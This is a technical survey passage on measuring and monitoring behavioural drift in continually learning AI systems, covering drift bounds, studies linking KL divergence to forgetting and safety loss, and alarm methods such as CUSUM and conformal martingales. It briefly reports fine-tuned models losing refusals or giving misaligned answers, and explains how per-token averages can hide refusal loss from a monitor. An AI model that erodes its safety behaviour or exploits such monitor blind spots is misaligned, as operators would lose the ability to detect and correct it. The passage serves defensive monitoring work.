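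Kakade and Langford bound a policy's distance from the optimum, but the bound depends on how often the optimal policy visits each state. Suppose that, averaged over the states the current policy visits, no other policy has an advantage above ε. The gap is then at most ε/(1 − γ) times a mismatch factor, where γ is the discount and the mismatch factor is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often the current one does. If the optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a state where the current policy spends 0.1%, the factor is at least 100. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is then at least 0.001 × 100 × 100 = 10, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. A policy can therefore look nearly optimal in the states it visits and still be far from optimal, if it rarely reaches states that the optimal policy visits often.

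Bychkov's last theorem states that the error doesn't accumulate without limit. The proof relies on the fact that the three parts of the bound don't depend on time, but each part covers only one step, cycle or update, so the losses could still add up. To prevent this, learning also has to repair some of the damage. If each cycle removes a fifth of the existing gap and adds at most 0.1, the gap settles at no more than 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If nothing repairs it, the gap could grow by 10 over 100 cycles. Bychkov acknowledges that whether each meta-learning cycle brings the system closer to acceptable behaviour is an open question.

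Bychkov also acknowledges that the bounds are worst-case estimates, that the horizon of ten is a heuristic, and that the analysis leaves out communication delays and hostile interference. The analysis also relies on what Bychkov calls its central assumption, that embedding drift reduces reward no more in the real, changing swarm than in a fixed reference process. The course chapter *Approximate Planning* lists a more general form of the performance difference lemma, for different policies in different processes. Using that form would probably be better than making this assumption, but someone would then have to measure how much the process itself changes.

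Bychkov does not run a simulation or experiment either, and leaves experimental validation to future work. The "numerical illustrations" put assumed values into the formulas, and the constants 5 and 3 are described only as typical or estimated.

### Step limits and robustness margins

The useful part of Bychkov's paper is a rule for choosing the size of updates. If n weight updates happen between two policy updates, and the operator wants to keep the resulting policy drift below d, it is enough to keep every step below

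d / (L_π · L_φ · n)

For d = 0.05 in the example, the limit would be 0.05/(3 × 5 × 100), or about 0.000033, a third of the current limit. If all N drones can move at once, the operator should also divide it by √N. A similar condition on embedding drift, which Bychkov calls necessary, is only sufficient, because actual drift may be well below the bound.

The bound on embedding drift depends as much on the number of steps as on their size. If the policy updated every 20 seconds instead of every 2, the bound would rise from 0.05 to 0.5.

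Adding a term that shrinks the weights to the Hebbian rule is useful because it keeps the weights bounded. Bychkov argues that the rule also needs this term to stop the steps from growing without limit, but while the step limit is in force, no step can exceed 0.0001, however large the weights become.

The safety result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on any of these bounds. Bychkov freezes the weights that produce safety responses and isolates them from the ones that learn, so the same dangerous input always produces the same safety response. This avoids the problem of a frozen readout on a changing representation, provided the whole path from sensor to response is frozen. Freezing doesn't guarantee that the original response was right.

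Bychkov introduces a robustness margin for meta-learning. For each requirement on the swarm, such as the step limit, the margin is the distance from the current meta-learning settings to the nearest ones that violate it. An update shorter than the smallest margin can't break any requirement, and it reduces each margin by at most the update's length. In the example, each meta-update has a length of at most 0.00001, so if the smallest margin is 0.01, reaching a violation would take at least 1,000 updates, or about five and a half hours.

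This follows from the definition, but it gives the operator an early warning if the margin can be calculated. The calculation is straightforward for linear requirements and difficult for others. A numerical search may miss the closest settings that fail, so it tends to overestimate the margin, and treating its result as the true distance would be risky.

Taken together, the bounds suggest five quantities to monitor:

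- the largest weight change in any step
- the number of weight updates between two policy updates
- the embedding drift in each cycle, divided by the weight drift
- the policy drift, divided by the embedding drift
- the smallest robustness margin

The two ratios test the assumed constants. If embedding drift is ever more than five times the weight drift, then L_φ = 5 is wrong and any limit based on it is unreliable. Ratios below 5 don't prove the assumption, because a later update could move the weights in a direction that affects the embeddings more.

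### Estimating and enforcing the constants in large networks

Bychkov's encoder takes a drone's weights as its input, so a designer can choose an encoder with a small constant. A language model's weights are instead the parameters of the network that computes the representation, so a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones.

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) shows how the constants combine. Let K_l be the sensitivity of layer l to its own weights and Q_l its sensitivity to its input. The output of a network with q layers changes by at most

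K_q + Σ Q_q · … · Q_(l+1) · K_l, summed over l = 1 to q − 1

times the largest change in any single weight. If every K is 1 and every Q is 2, the total is 7 for three layers and about 4.3 billion for 32. If every Q is 1, it is only 32.

Attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens, adds a further difficulty. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The constant is finite for inputs within a fixed radius, according to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025). An operator would therefore have to establish a limit on the activations before using this constant.

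A network's exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute, so researchers use upper bounds instead. The simplest method multiplies the spectral norms of the layers, but its bound is often the loosest. Methods that give tighter bounds solve a large optimisation problem, which becomes impractical as networks grow. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) derives formulas that avoid the optimisation and improve on the best earlier method that also avoided it.

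Another approach is to keep the Lipschitz constant small during training. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the spectral norms of the weight matrices in several ways, such as dividing a matrix by its largest singular value or capping only the singular values that are too large. A small image classifier with a bound of 15.2 reached about 45% accuracy, the same as an ordinary one with a bound of 7,619.

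The results for language models were much less encouraging. A model with 145 million weights and a bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues matched the ordinary model only by letting the bound rise to 10^264. The bound limits sensitivity to inputs, but it also matters for weight drift because the effect of changing an early layer depends on how sensitive the later layers are to their inputs. With a bound that large, L_π·L_φ·D_w is above 1 for any weight change that a 32-bit number can represent.

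The model's measured behavior was far more moderate than its bound allowed. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bound is so high because it covers the worst case, in which every layer amplifies a change as much as it can, all in the same direction.

Local estimates are more realistic than worst-case bounds. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders* (2026) derives bounds for each weight matrix from the fact that a Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the allowed range. An operator can instead calculate the gradient at the current weights on a set of probe inputs. In the toy recommender, the gradient with respect to w1 for the sport reader is 0.197 at t1, which is closer to the actual change of 0.150 than the bound of 0.354 is. But probes give only a lower limit on the true constant,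 because the gradient may be larger for other inputs or after further training. The result can therefore forecast the effect of a small update but not guarantee it.

Step limits are easier to enforce than Lipschitz constants, even in a large model. Newhouse and colleagues trained with Muon, an update rule that can keep the spectral norm of each change to a matrix below the learning rate. After 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.0001, no matrix can have moved by more than 0.1 in that norm, apart from the effect of weight decay. This reliably limits weight drift, but an operator who has both versions of the model will usually learn far more about how the policy changed by comparing their outputs on probe inputs than by multiplying the limit by a worst-case constant.

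## Whether measured drift predicts lost abilities or unsafe behaviour

Worst-case bounds are too loose for an operator to judge whether a given amount of drift has done any damage. The alternative is to train many models, measure each one's drift in several ways, test which abilities it has lost, and see which drift measure best matches those losses. Researchers have done this mostly for forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through new training. Safety is a separate question because a model can keep all its chemistry knowledge and still stop refusing dangerous chemistry questions.

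### A small network with many right answers

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the most measures, using a three-layer network small enough to retrain hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one (ParityMNIST), using 500 images for each task. In ParityMNIST, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers to a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on the digit task alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

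Because ParityMNIST accepts any digit of the correct parity, two networks can be equally accurate after drifting by very different amounts. Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and the odd digits 0.10 in total. It can become fully accurate on that image by spreading the 0.10 evenly over the even digits, which gives a reverse KL of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. Always answering "0" for that image is just as accurate, but gives a reverse KL of ln(1/0.18), or 1.71.

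Shenfeld and colleagues used five training methods. Two were supervised fine-tuning with arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Two were reinforcement learning that rewarded any answer of the right parity, one with a KL penalty and one without. The fifth was supervised fine-tuning on "oracle" labels, chosen to be fully correct while staying as close as possible to the starting network. Each method produced about 500 checkpoints. For each drift measure, they fitted a quadratic curve predicting forgetting from drift and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

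| Measure of drift | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

Forward KL predicted forgetting best because supervised and reinforcement-learning checkpoints fell on a single curve. Activation change gave a different curve for each kind of training, so one curve fitted all the checkpoints poorly. An adaptive system that always uses the same training rule would have only one such curve, so activation change might predict its forgetting better than it did in the table.

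The Fisher-weighted norm's R² of only 0.58 is surprising. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, so for small updates this norm should approximate the KL on the clothing images. The R² may be low because many of the updates were too large for the approximation.

The oracle labels provide better evidence than the R² values because the researchers deliberately changed the KL in that experiment. If a low KL protects old abilities, supervised fine-tuning should forget little when its labels keep the KL low. With the oracle labels, it did forget little, and it retained more than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

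However, these results all come from one small network and one pair of tasks. Many of the 500 checkpoints per method come from the same training runs, so they are not 500 independent tests.

### Language models and a robot

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. They tested the language model's old abilities on six benchmarks, including common sense and coding, and the robot's by having it open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning left the old scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them as performance on the new task improved, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. On science questions, Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all showed the same trade-off.

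Forward KL reached an R² of 0.71 on the language models, compared with 0.96 on the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. The table comparing forward KL with other measures covers only the small network, so it doesn't show whether forward KL would also rank first on a language model.

Representation drift was greater in language models trained with supervised fine-tuning than in those trained with reinforcement learning. Similarity to the original model was 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.94 after reinforcement learning, although the models were about equally good at the new task. These scores came from random Wikipedia paragraphs and a variant of CKA that compares only neighbouring points. But this comparison can't show how well the measure would predict forgetting within either kind of training.

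In the Princeton study *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, but that forgetting was less closely linked to KL. They trained models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks. The supervised models learned either from their own correct answers or from those of a much larger model. Each cell below gives the average loss on the other tasks in percentage points, with the forward KL in brackets.

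| Model and new task | Trained on own answers | Trained on larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
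| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

In every row, the model trained by reinforcement learning has the lowest KL and the smallest loss. But of the two supervised models, the one with the higher KL lost less in four of the six rows. KL values from different tasks are even harder to compare. The Llama model trained on arithmetic by reinforcement learning has a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing, while the Qwen model trained on its own answers to knowledge questions has a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points.

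The correlation over all 18 models is 0.52, or an R² of 0.27 for a straight line. Several differences between the studies could explain why this is so much lower than the ParityMNIST result. The ParityMNIST runs all shared one task, whereas Chen and colleagues pooled three, with KL values more than ten times higher for arithmetic than for the other two. They estimated each KL from only 100 examples and had 18 models instead of hundreds of checkpoints. A straight line also fits a curved relationship less well than a quadratic does.

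The two studies therefore conflict less than one would expect from their headline figures. When comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same task, both found much less forgetting where KL was much lower. But the Princeton results give an operator little reason to trust a single KL limit across different tasks, or to treat a small difference in KL as meaningful.

Both studies also trace the benefit of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own current outputs. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning could get most of this benefit if the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. But in their simulations with simple probability distributions, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from anything the starting policy produced.

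Some of the measured forgetting may be a change in how a model answers rather than a loss of ability. After supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles, a Llama model with 8 billion weights went from winning 41.6% of chat comparisons against GPT-4 to winning none. The fall to zero suggests that the model had started treating ordinary messages as puzzles. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining, or a carefully chosen prompt, restored forgotten abilities. Users get bad answers either way, but the distinction affects how easily an operator can repair the system.

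### KL on new and old tasks

These studies measured KL on inputs from the new task, although they were investigating the effect on old tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) instead derives an upper bound on the reward a model can lose on an old task. The bound depends on the model's average KL per token, measured on text the old policy generates for that task. Limiting KL on the new task prevents forgetting only if the new data are sufficiently close to the old data.

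In the toy recommender, the update to w1 changed the policy for the sport reader but not for the politics reader. If sport is the new task and politics the old one, the system has drifted on the new task without forgetting the old one. If the update had changed w2 instead, KL on the new task would be zero no matter how badly the system served politics readers.

A large neural network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so a change in its answers to one task usually comes with changes in its answers to others. The size of those changes depends on how much the tasks overlap. With one network and one pair of tasks, the overlap may stay similar from run to run, which would explain the single curve for ParityMNIST. The overlap would vary between the three tasks used by Chen and colleagues.

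Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task because a general-purpose model has too many earlier abilities to test them all. An operator doesn't need to cover every ability, and can use a stored reference snapshot to measure KL directly on probe inputs for the ones that matter most.

Even on old tasks, a high KL doesn't prove that anything has been lost, because a model can word its answers differently without making them worse. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on science questions, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised learning. On the tasks used to test retention, the reinforcement-learning model had the larger forward KL but retained more of its earlier ability than the supervised model.

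Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that the survival of internal circuits explains retention better than KL does. They searched each model for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that it used to answer chemistry questions. About 68% of the original model's heads were still in use after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. This is weak evidence about old abilities, because they looked for heads involved in the new task, not in common sense or coding. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so they compared a model trained in two stages with one trained in a single stage. The result still counts against treating KL as a universal measure of damage, but they tested only one model.

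Part of the KL on a new task is also simply what it takes to learn the task. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) uses a formula that makes this part explicit. If the old policy succeeds with probability z and the new one with probability α, the reverse KL is at least

α ln(α/z) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − z))

Any KL above this minimum comes from changing the mix of successful responses or the mix of failures. Raising the success rate from 20% to 80% requires a KL of at least 0.83, and raising it from 1% to 80% requires at least 3.19. A KL of 3.5 would therefore be mostly unnecessary on the easier task but close to the minimum on the harder one, which is another reason to calibrate a limit separately for each task.

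### Small models trained on three tasks in turn

The study by Paula and colleagues is closer to the situation of an adaptive system, which learns one thing after another. They trained a single low-rank adapter on central-bank statements, then science questions, then arithmetic, and did this for three models with about a billion weights each. The table shows average accuracy on all three tasks, with KL divergence from the original model in brackets. The starting accuracies are calculated from the gains they report.

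| Model | Before training | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 40.4% | 52.2% (3.0) | 43.8% (3.7) | 32.0% (8.0) |
| Qwen | 38.0% | 52.4% (0.5) | 61.0% (0.4) | 59.1% (3.3) |
| Llama | 42.5% | 53.7% (0.5) | 57.8% (0.7) | 48.5% (3.8) |

Gemma drifted furthest and was the only model to finish with a lower average score than it started with. However, the timing of its drift poorly predicted when it lost its skills. When Gemma was trained on science, its score on the bank statement task it had just learned fell by 24 points, while its KL rose only from 3.0 to 3.7. When its KL then jumped to 8.0, its scores on the two earlier tasks fell by about 15 points combined.

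Training on arithmetic also lowered all three models' arithmetic scores by 11 to 21 points. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to skip the working. Such a change would easily show up in KL, because Paula and colleagues measured it only at the first token of each answer, where a model either starts an explanation or writes a number. A large KL did coincide with harmful training here, but a harmless switch from long answers to short ones could have produced a similar reading.

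Across 18 checkpoints, the correlation between KL and average accuracy was −0.683. It was −0.847 when the tasks came in the order above but only −0.286 in reverse order, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine checkpoints. The correlation for the original order also depends heavily on Gemma's last checkpoint, without which it weakens to about −0.57. Paula and colleagues conclude that KL is useful for describing drift but isn't yet a calibrated predictor, and that it needs further validation before anyone uses it to set limits.

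### Adapters that forgot very little

Davion and Rui tested whether KL can distinguish between models that have all kept most of their abilities. None of their 27 adapters lost more than 3.0 percentage points on average across five benchmarks, but losses on individual benchmarks reached 8.3 points in instruction following and 6.1 in coding. General knowledge scores never changed by more than 0.21 points.

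KL per token had a rank correlation of −0.188 with the change in accuracy on earlier tasks. With 27 adapters, a correlation weaker than about 0.38 is hard to distinguish from zero. KL per response had a stronger correlation, −0.480. The figures in the paper's appendix give a rank correlation of about −0.50 for the L2 norm of the same adapters' weight updates. The weight norm therefore tracked the change in accuracy as well as the better KL measure did, contrary to what the ParityMNIST table would suggest.

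The two results may be compatible. Shenfeld and colleagues pooled several training methods, which can move the weights by different amounts for the same change in behaviour. Davion and Rui used one base model, one objective, one adapter rank and the same number of training steps. An operator whose system always learns in the same way is closer to Davion and Rui's setup, so it could be worth calibrating weight drift against that system's own history. But a correlation of 0.5 from single training runs is not enough to justify replacing the benchmarks with weight drift. Since all the adapters lost so little, random differences between runs could account for much of the variation.

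### Loss of safety

The main evidence that drift size tracks safety comes from *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). It plots safety and helpfulness scores after fine-tuning against the KL divergence per token from the model before fine-tuning. Both scores fall as KL grows, and most training settings stay at or below 0.3 nats per token. Because helpfulness falls along with safety, a general decline in quality could explain some of the pattern.

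Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among their tests because fine-tuning often erodes safety, and they cite earlier work in which this happened without the user intending it. But they averaged the safety results with those from mathematics and other tasks, so their correlation of 0.52 doesn't show how well KL predicts the safety results or the other results separately.

The monitoring experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, described in the section on representation drift, gives a clearer reason to doubt that the amount of drift predicts unsafe behaviour. Two runs of the same model drifted equally far, but one gave misaligned answers about seven times as often as the other, so what the model had learned mattered more than how far it had drifted.

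A per-token average can hide changes such as the loss of refusals. Suppose a model began its responses to harmful requests with a refusal 99% of the time before an update and 1% of the time after it. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, the forward KL at that token is 0.99 ln 99 − 0.01 ln 99, or about 4.5 nats. If the old refusals were 200 tokens long and their other tokens are as likely as before, the average is 0.023 nats per token, far below 0.3. If harmful requests make up one in 1,000 probes and nothing else has changed, the average over all probes is about 0.00002 nats per token.

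The opposite change, from almost never refusing to almost always refusing, gives the same KL at the first token. Even when average KL is low, an operator therefore needs to measure refusals directly, both on harmful requests and on harmless requests that look similar.

### Drift through memory and context

A system's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, if it keeps notes, stores past conversations or works through one very long session. An operator can measure this drift by running each probe input twice on the same model, once with an empty memory and once with the current one. For example, if a support agent approves 10% of test refund requests with no notes and 35% with its accumulated notes, the notes account for a total variation distance of 0.25. Removing notes one at a time could then reveal which ones are responsible.

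Context can change a policy. In Davion and Rui's experiments, the model and the frozen copy it learns to match start with identical weights, so all of the difference between them comes from the extra help given to the copy. It is harder to tell whether ordinary use causes gradual, harmful change.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes groups of language-model agents that gradually depart from their intended behaviour without any change in their parameters. It reports that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that the task success rate falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative drop of 42%.

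These figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows, not from deployed agents. Rath modelled the behaviour of systems built on GPT-4 and two Claude models, and took the correct answers from the simulation's own settings. The speed of the decline therefore depends on Rath's assumptions about how agents change. Rath labels the results as simulated or projected, but also says in the discussion that they validate drift as a critical reliability concern, which a simulation can't do.

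Rath's measure, the Agent Stability Index, combines 12 components, including how consistent the answers are, which tools the agents use, how well the agents agree and how often people intervene. A score of 1 means perfect stability, and the first 20 interactions serve as the reference. Rath finds that systems scoring below 0.70 need about three times as many human interventions as systems scoring above 0.85. This result is partly circular, because a higher rate of intervention lowers the index. To test whether such an index predicts harm, a researcher would have to leave the harm out of the index and measure it separately on real agents.

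Marín and Chaudhary (2026) already use Rath's numbers in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* to support their claim that agents without adaptive controls break at least one operating limit within hundreds of operations of the first sign of trouble. They cite Rath's 42% and 73 interactions under the heading "Anchoring to observed data", although they mention that Rath simulated the workflows. Their other source is a two-week exercise in which researchers deliberately attacked live agents and recorded 11 failures. The exercise is evidence that agents can fail, but it doesn't show how quickly they drift in ordinary use.

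## From a series of measurements to an alarm and a decision

Suppose an operator measures policy drift after every update, and today's reading is 0.031. The operator needs to know whether this update moved the system further than acceptable updates usually do, so the right null distribution is the spread of readings that acceptable updates produce. An ordinary statistical test, which would compare the reading with no change, is of little use here because an adaptive system is already known to change with every update.

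### A null distribution from accepted learning

The operator first picks a period in which the system kept learning and after which testers re-evaluated it and found nothing wrong. Each update in that period contributes one drift reading, and a high percentile of these readings can serve as the alarm threshold. If the next update comes from the same process as 100 updates from that period, it has a 1 in 101 chance of producing the highest reading. A hundred updates are enough to set a threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 1% per reading, but not 0.1%. Collecting them takes about three weeks at one update every five hours.

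The re-evaluation is essential because, if refusals weakened slightly with each update during the chosen period, further weakening at the same rate would look normal. The period should also cover the usual range of conditions, since updates from a busy weekend may be larger than those from a quiet Monday.

Distance from a fixed snapshot needs different treatment because it grows even when learning proceeds normally. If each accepted update moves the weights by 0.02 in an unrelated direction, the distance is about 0.2 after 100 updates and 0.4 after 400. A threshold of 0.25, chosen from the first 100 updates, would trigger an alarm after about 156, although nothing about the learning had changed. The operator can instead compare the distance with those in earlier accepted histories of the same length, or re-evaluate the system whenever the distance reaches a set limit, whatever the reason.

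### Matching the null to the measurement

The null distribution must also come from the same kind of measurement as the readings, with the same number of samples. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows how badly a mismatch can go wrong. The paper simulates 17 agents at a financial institution, grouped into three risk tiers. Each agent's baseline is the average embedding of its written reasoning over certified validation runs, 500 for the riskiest tier and 50 for the least risky. The drift reading is the cosine distance between this baseline and the average embedding of the agent's latest 100 runs.

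A common way to get a null distribution is to split the validation runs in half at random, many times, and measure the distance between the halves. For the riskiest tier, each half has 250 runs, so the sampling variance is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. An actual reading compares 500 runs with 100, which gives 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. Readings from an unchanged agent are therefore about 50% larger than those in the half-split null. With 128-dimensional embeddings like those in the simulation, the readings also cluster tightly, so the threshold, set at the null's 95th percentile, is only about 1.2 times the null's mean. Nearly every reading from an unchanged agent then exceeds it. Narayanan and Nagaraj found that about 90% did, and the three sound agents in this tier had readings more than 1.2 times the threshold.

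In the least risky tier, the threshold was instead too high. It came out at 0.126 when it should have been about 0.052, because comparing halves of 25 runs is much noisier than the real comparison. As a result, one altered agent received only a mild warning.

The remedy is a matched bootstrap. For the riskiest tier, it draws 500 runs and then 100 runs from the validation set, with replacement, measures the distance between the two samples' averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. With the new thresholds, all ten unaltered agents passed, scoring 0.6 to 0.9 times the threshold, and the monitor caught all seven altered ones, which scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The wide gap is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect small changes, because the simulation used synthetic vectors, a single random seed and a large alteration.

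Their null still represents no change, since all the validation runs come from one certified version. When the underlying model changes, Narayanan and Nagaraj suspend the agent and build a new baseline. A system that learns every five hours would be suspended most of the time. Its operator can keep the principle of matching but has to take the null readings from accepted updates. Narayanan and Nagaraj also warn that runs close together in time may resemble each other, and that resampling them one by one can then make the threshold too low. They suggest resampling blocks of consecutive runs.

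### A fixed threshold and a running total

Suppose that during accepted learning, the readings are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.005. A three-sigma threshold of 0.035 gives a false alarm about once in 740 readings. Then the mean rises to 0.025 and stays there, perhaps because a new source of feedback makes each update larger. Only 2.3% of the new readings exceed 0.035, so the alarm takes 44 readings on average, or about nine days if readings are five hours apart. It has a 17% chance of going off within the first eight readings.

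A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, catches this kind of change much sooner because it adds up small excesses. After each reading x_t, the operator calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 0.020 − 0.0025)

and raises an alarm when S_t reaches a limit, here 0.020. The 0.0025 is an allowance, usually half of the smallest rise worth detecting. Before the rise, each reading changes the sum by −0.0025 on average, so it keeps falling back to zero. Afterwards each reading adds 0.0025 on average, and in expectation the sum reaches 0.020 after eight readings. One possible sequence is:

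| Reading | Excess over 0.0225 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.024 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 0.019 | −0.0035 | 0 |
| 0.027 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| 0.026 | 0.0035 | 0.0080 |
| 0.029 | 0.0065 | 0.0145 |
| 0.023 | 0.0005 | 0.0150 |
| 0.028 | 0.0055 | 0.0205 (alarm) |

No reading in the table comes near 0.035.

The comparison slightly favors CUSUM, because at this limit it gives false alarms more often than the three-sigma rule, about once in 340 readings. Raising the limit to 0.024 makes the two false-alarm rates about the same, and CUSUM's average delay is still only about ten readings. The three-sigma rule is better at detecting a sudden large jump. If the mean jumped to 0.040, the rule would catch it on the first reading 84% of the time, while CUSUM would typically need two readings. Both methods take almost no computation, so an operator can run them side by side, though this produces a few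 more false alarms.

These rates hold only if the readings are independent. If successive readings share data, high readings tend to cluster and push the sum over its limit. Replaying CUSUM over the accepted history in its original order is a more reliable way to choose the limit than using a formula.

### A baseline that moves

Instead of a fixed mean and standard deviation, a monitor can keep running estimates of both and measure how unusual each reading is compared with recent ones. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, uses such a running z-score for an image classifier that adapts during use, without being told the right answers. The classifier adjusts a small set of its weights to make its predictions more confident. Over a long stream of images, this can make it confidently wrong about nearly everything. An earlier method, RDumb, restores the original weights at fixed intervals, typically every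 1,000 steps. RDumb++ restores them when

|x_t − μ_t| / σ_t > 2.5

where μ_t and σ_t are exponential moving averages of the mean and spread. The reading x_t is either the entropy of the classifier's prediction or the KL between that prediction and a reference.

Each test stream contained a million images, with distortions such as fog and frost that kept changing. Average accuracy was 16.8% without adaptation and 41.6% with resets at fixed intervals. It rose to 44.2% when the entropy score triggered the resets and 43.8% when the KL score did. Most of the gain came from the streams where the distortions changed fastest. The threshold mattered about as much as the choice of score, since accuracy was 43.5% with a threshold of 2.0 and 42.8% with 3.0.

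A false alarm does little harm here because the classifier soon adapts again. If the readings were normally distributed, a two-sided threshold of 2.5 would raise a false alarm about once in 80 readings. That rate would be intolerable if every alarm required a full safety evaluation. The readings come from live images rather than fixed probe inputs, so they also pick up data drift, which suits Mishra's purpose.

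The larger problem with a moving baseline is that it follows slow drift. Suppose the average gives each new reading a weight of 0.1, and drift per update rises from its earlier mean of 0.020 by 0.0001 per reading. The average then trails the readings by only 0.001, a fifth of a standard deviation. After 200 updates, the system is drifting twice as fast as before, but no single reading has looked very unusual. A CUSUM that keeps the original mean would reach its limit of 0.020 after about 45 readings.

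### Checking after every update

Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on fresh data, has a 51% chance of raising at least one false alarm in two weeks. Some tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks.

These tests work like a series of bets. Each new reading gets a conformal p-value, which is the share of all readings so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one (with ties broken at random). If the readings are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that p-values will be low, multiplying the stake by 1.5 − p each time. As long as nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the stake doesn't tend to grow, and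 by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching c is at most 1/c. If the alarm is set to go off when the stake reaches 100, the chance of it ever going off when nothing has changed is therefore at most 1%.

If drift rises and every p-value is 0.2, the stake grows 1.3-fold per reading and passes 100 after 18 readings. The stake can grow at most 1.5-fold per reading, so raising the alarm takes at least 12 readings, even if they are all extreme. This bet is too slow to catch a sudden disaster, so the operator would still want a fixed threshold for that. A lasting rise also starts to look normal as new readings join the old ones used for comparison, so it helps to begin with a long record of accepted updates.

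Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, extend the method to allow for changes that the operator expects. Their running example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts seeing more young adults, whom the model already handles well, an unweighted test may raise an alarm for no good reason. A weighted conformal martingale (a martingale is a process like the stake, with no expected gain or loss) gives each earlier case its own weight w_i:

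p = Σ w_i · [1 if score i is higher than the new score, u if it is equal, 0 otherwise]

The weights add up to 1, the new case is included in the sum, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. Cases that resemble the current patients get more weight. WATCH estimates the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. A second, unweighted martingale tracks the inputs alone. If it stays low while the main one raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

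When the mix of people in medical-expenditure records changed harmlessly, the unweighted test raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted test did not. With the chance of a false alarm limited to 1%, the weighted test needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 readings to detect harmful changes in three datasets. An earlier method that tracks prediction errors directly needed 537, 603 and 803. A variant of the weighted test needed only 102, 156 and 143, but it guarantees only a long average wait before a false alarm. This weaker guarantee may suit an operator who plans to restart the monitor regularly anyway.

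WATCH monitors a fixed predictor as its data change, so using it for system drift takes some care. Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem after publishing it because the first versions left out a condition they call bag sufficiency. Under this condition, each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. They give a three-observation counterexample to show that the theorem can fail without it. The condition holds automatically for the data shifts in their experiments, but a series of drift readings could easily break it because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. An operator could weight earlier updates by how similar their training batches were to the current batch, but would first need to check on accepted history that the resulting p-values look uniform and independent.

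### Matching the response to the evidence

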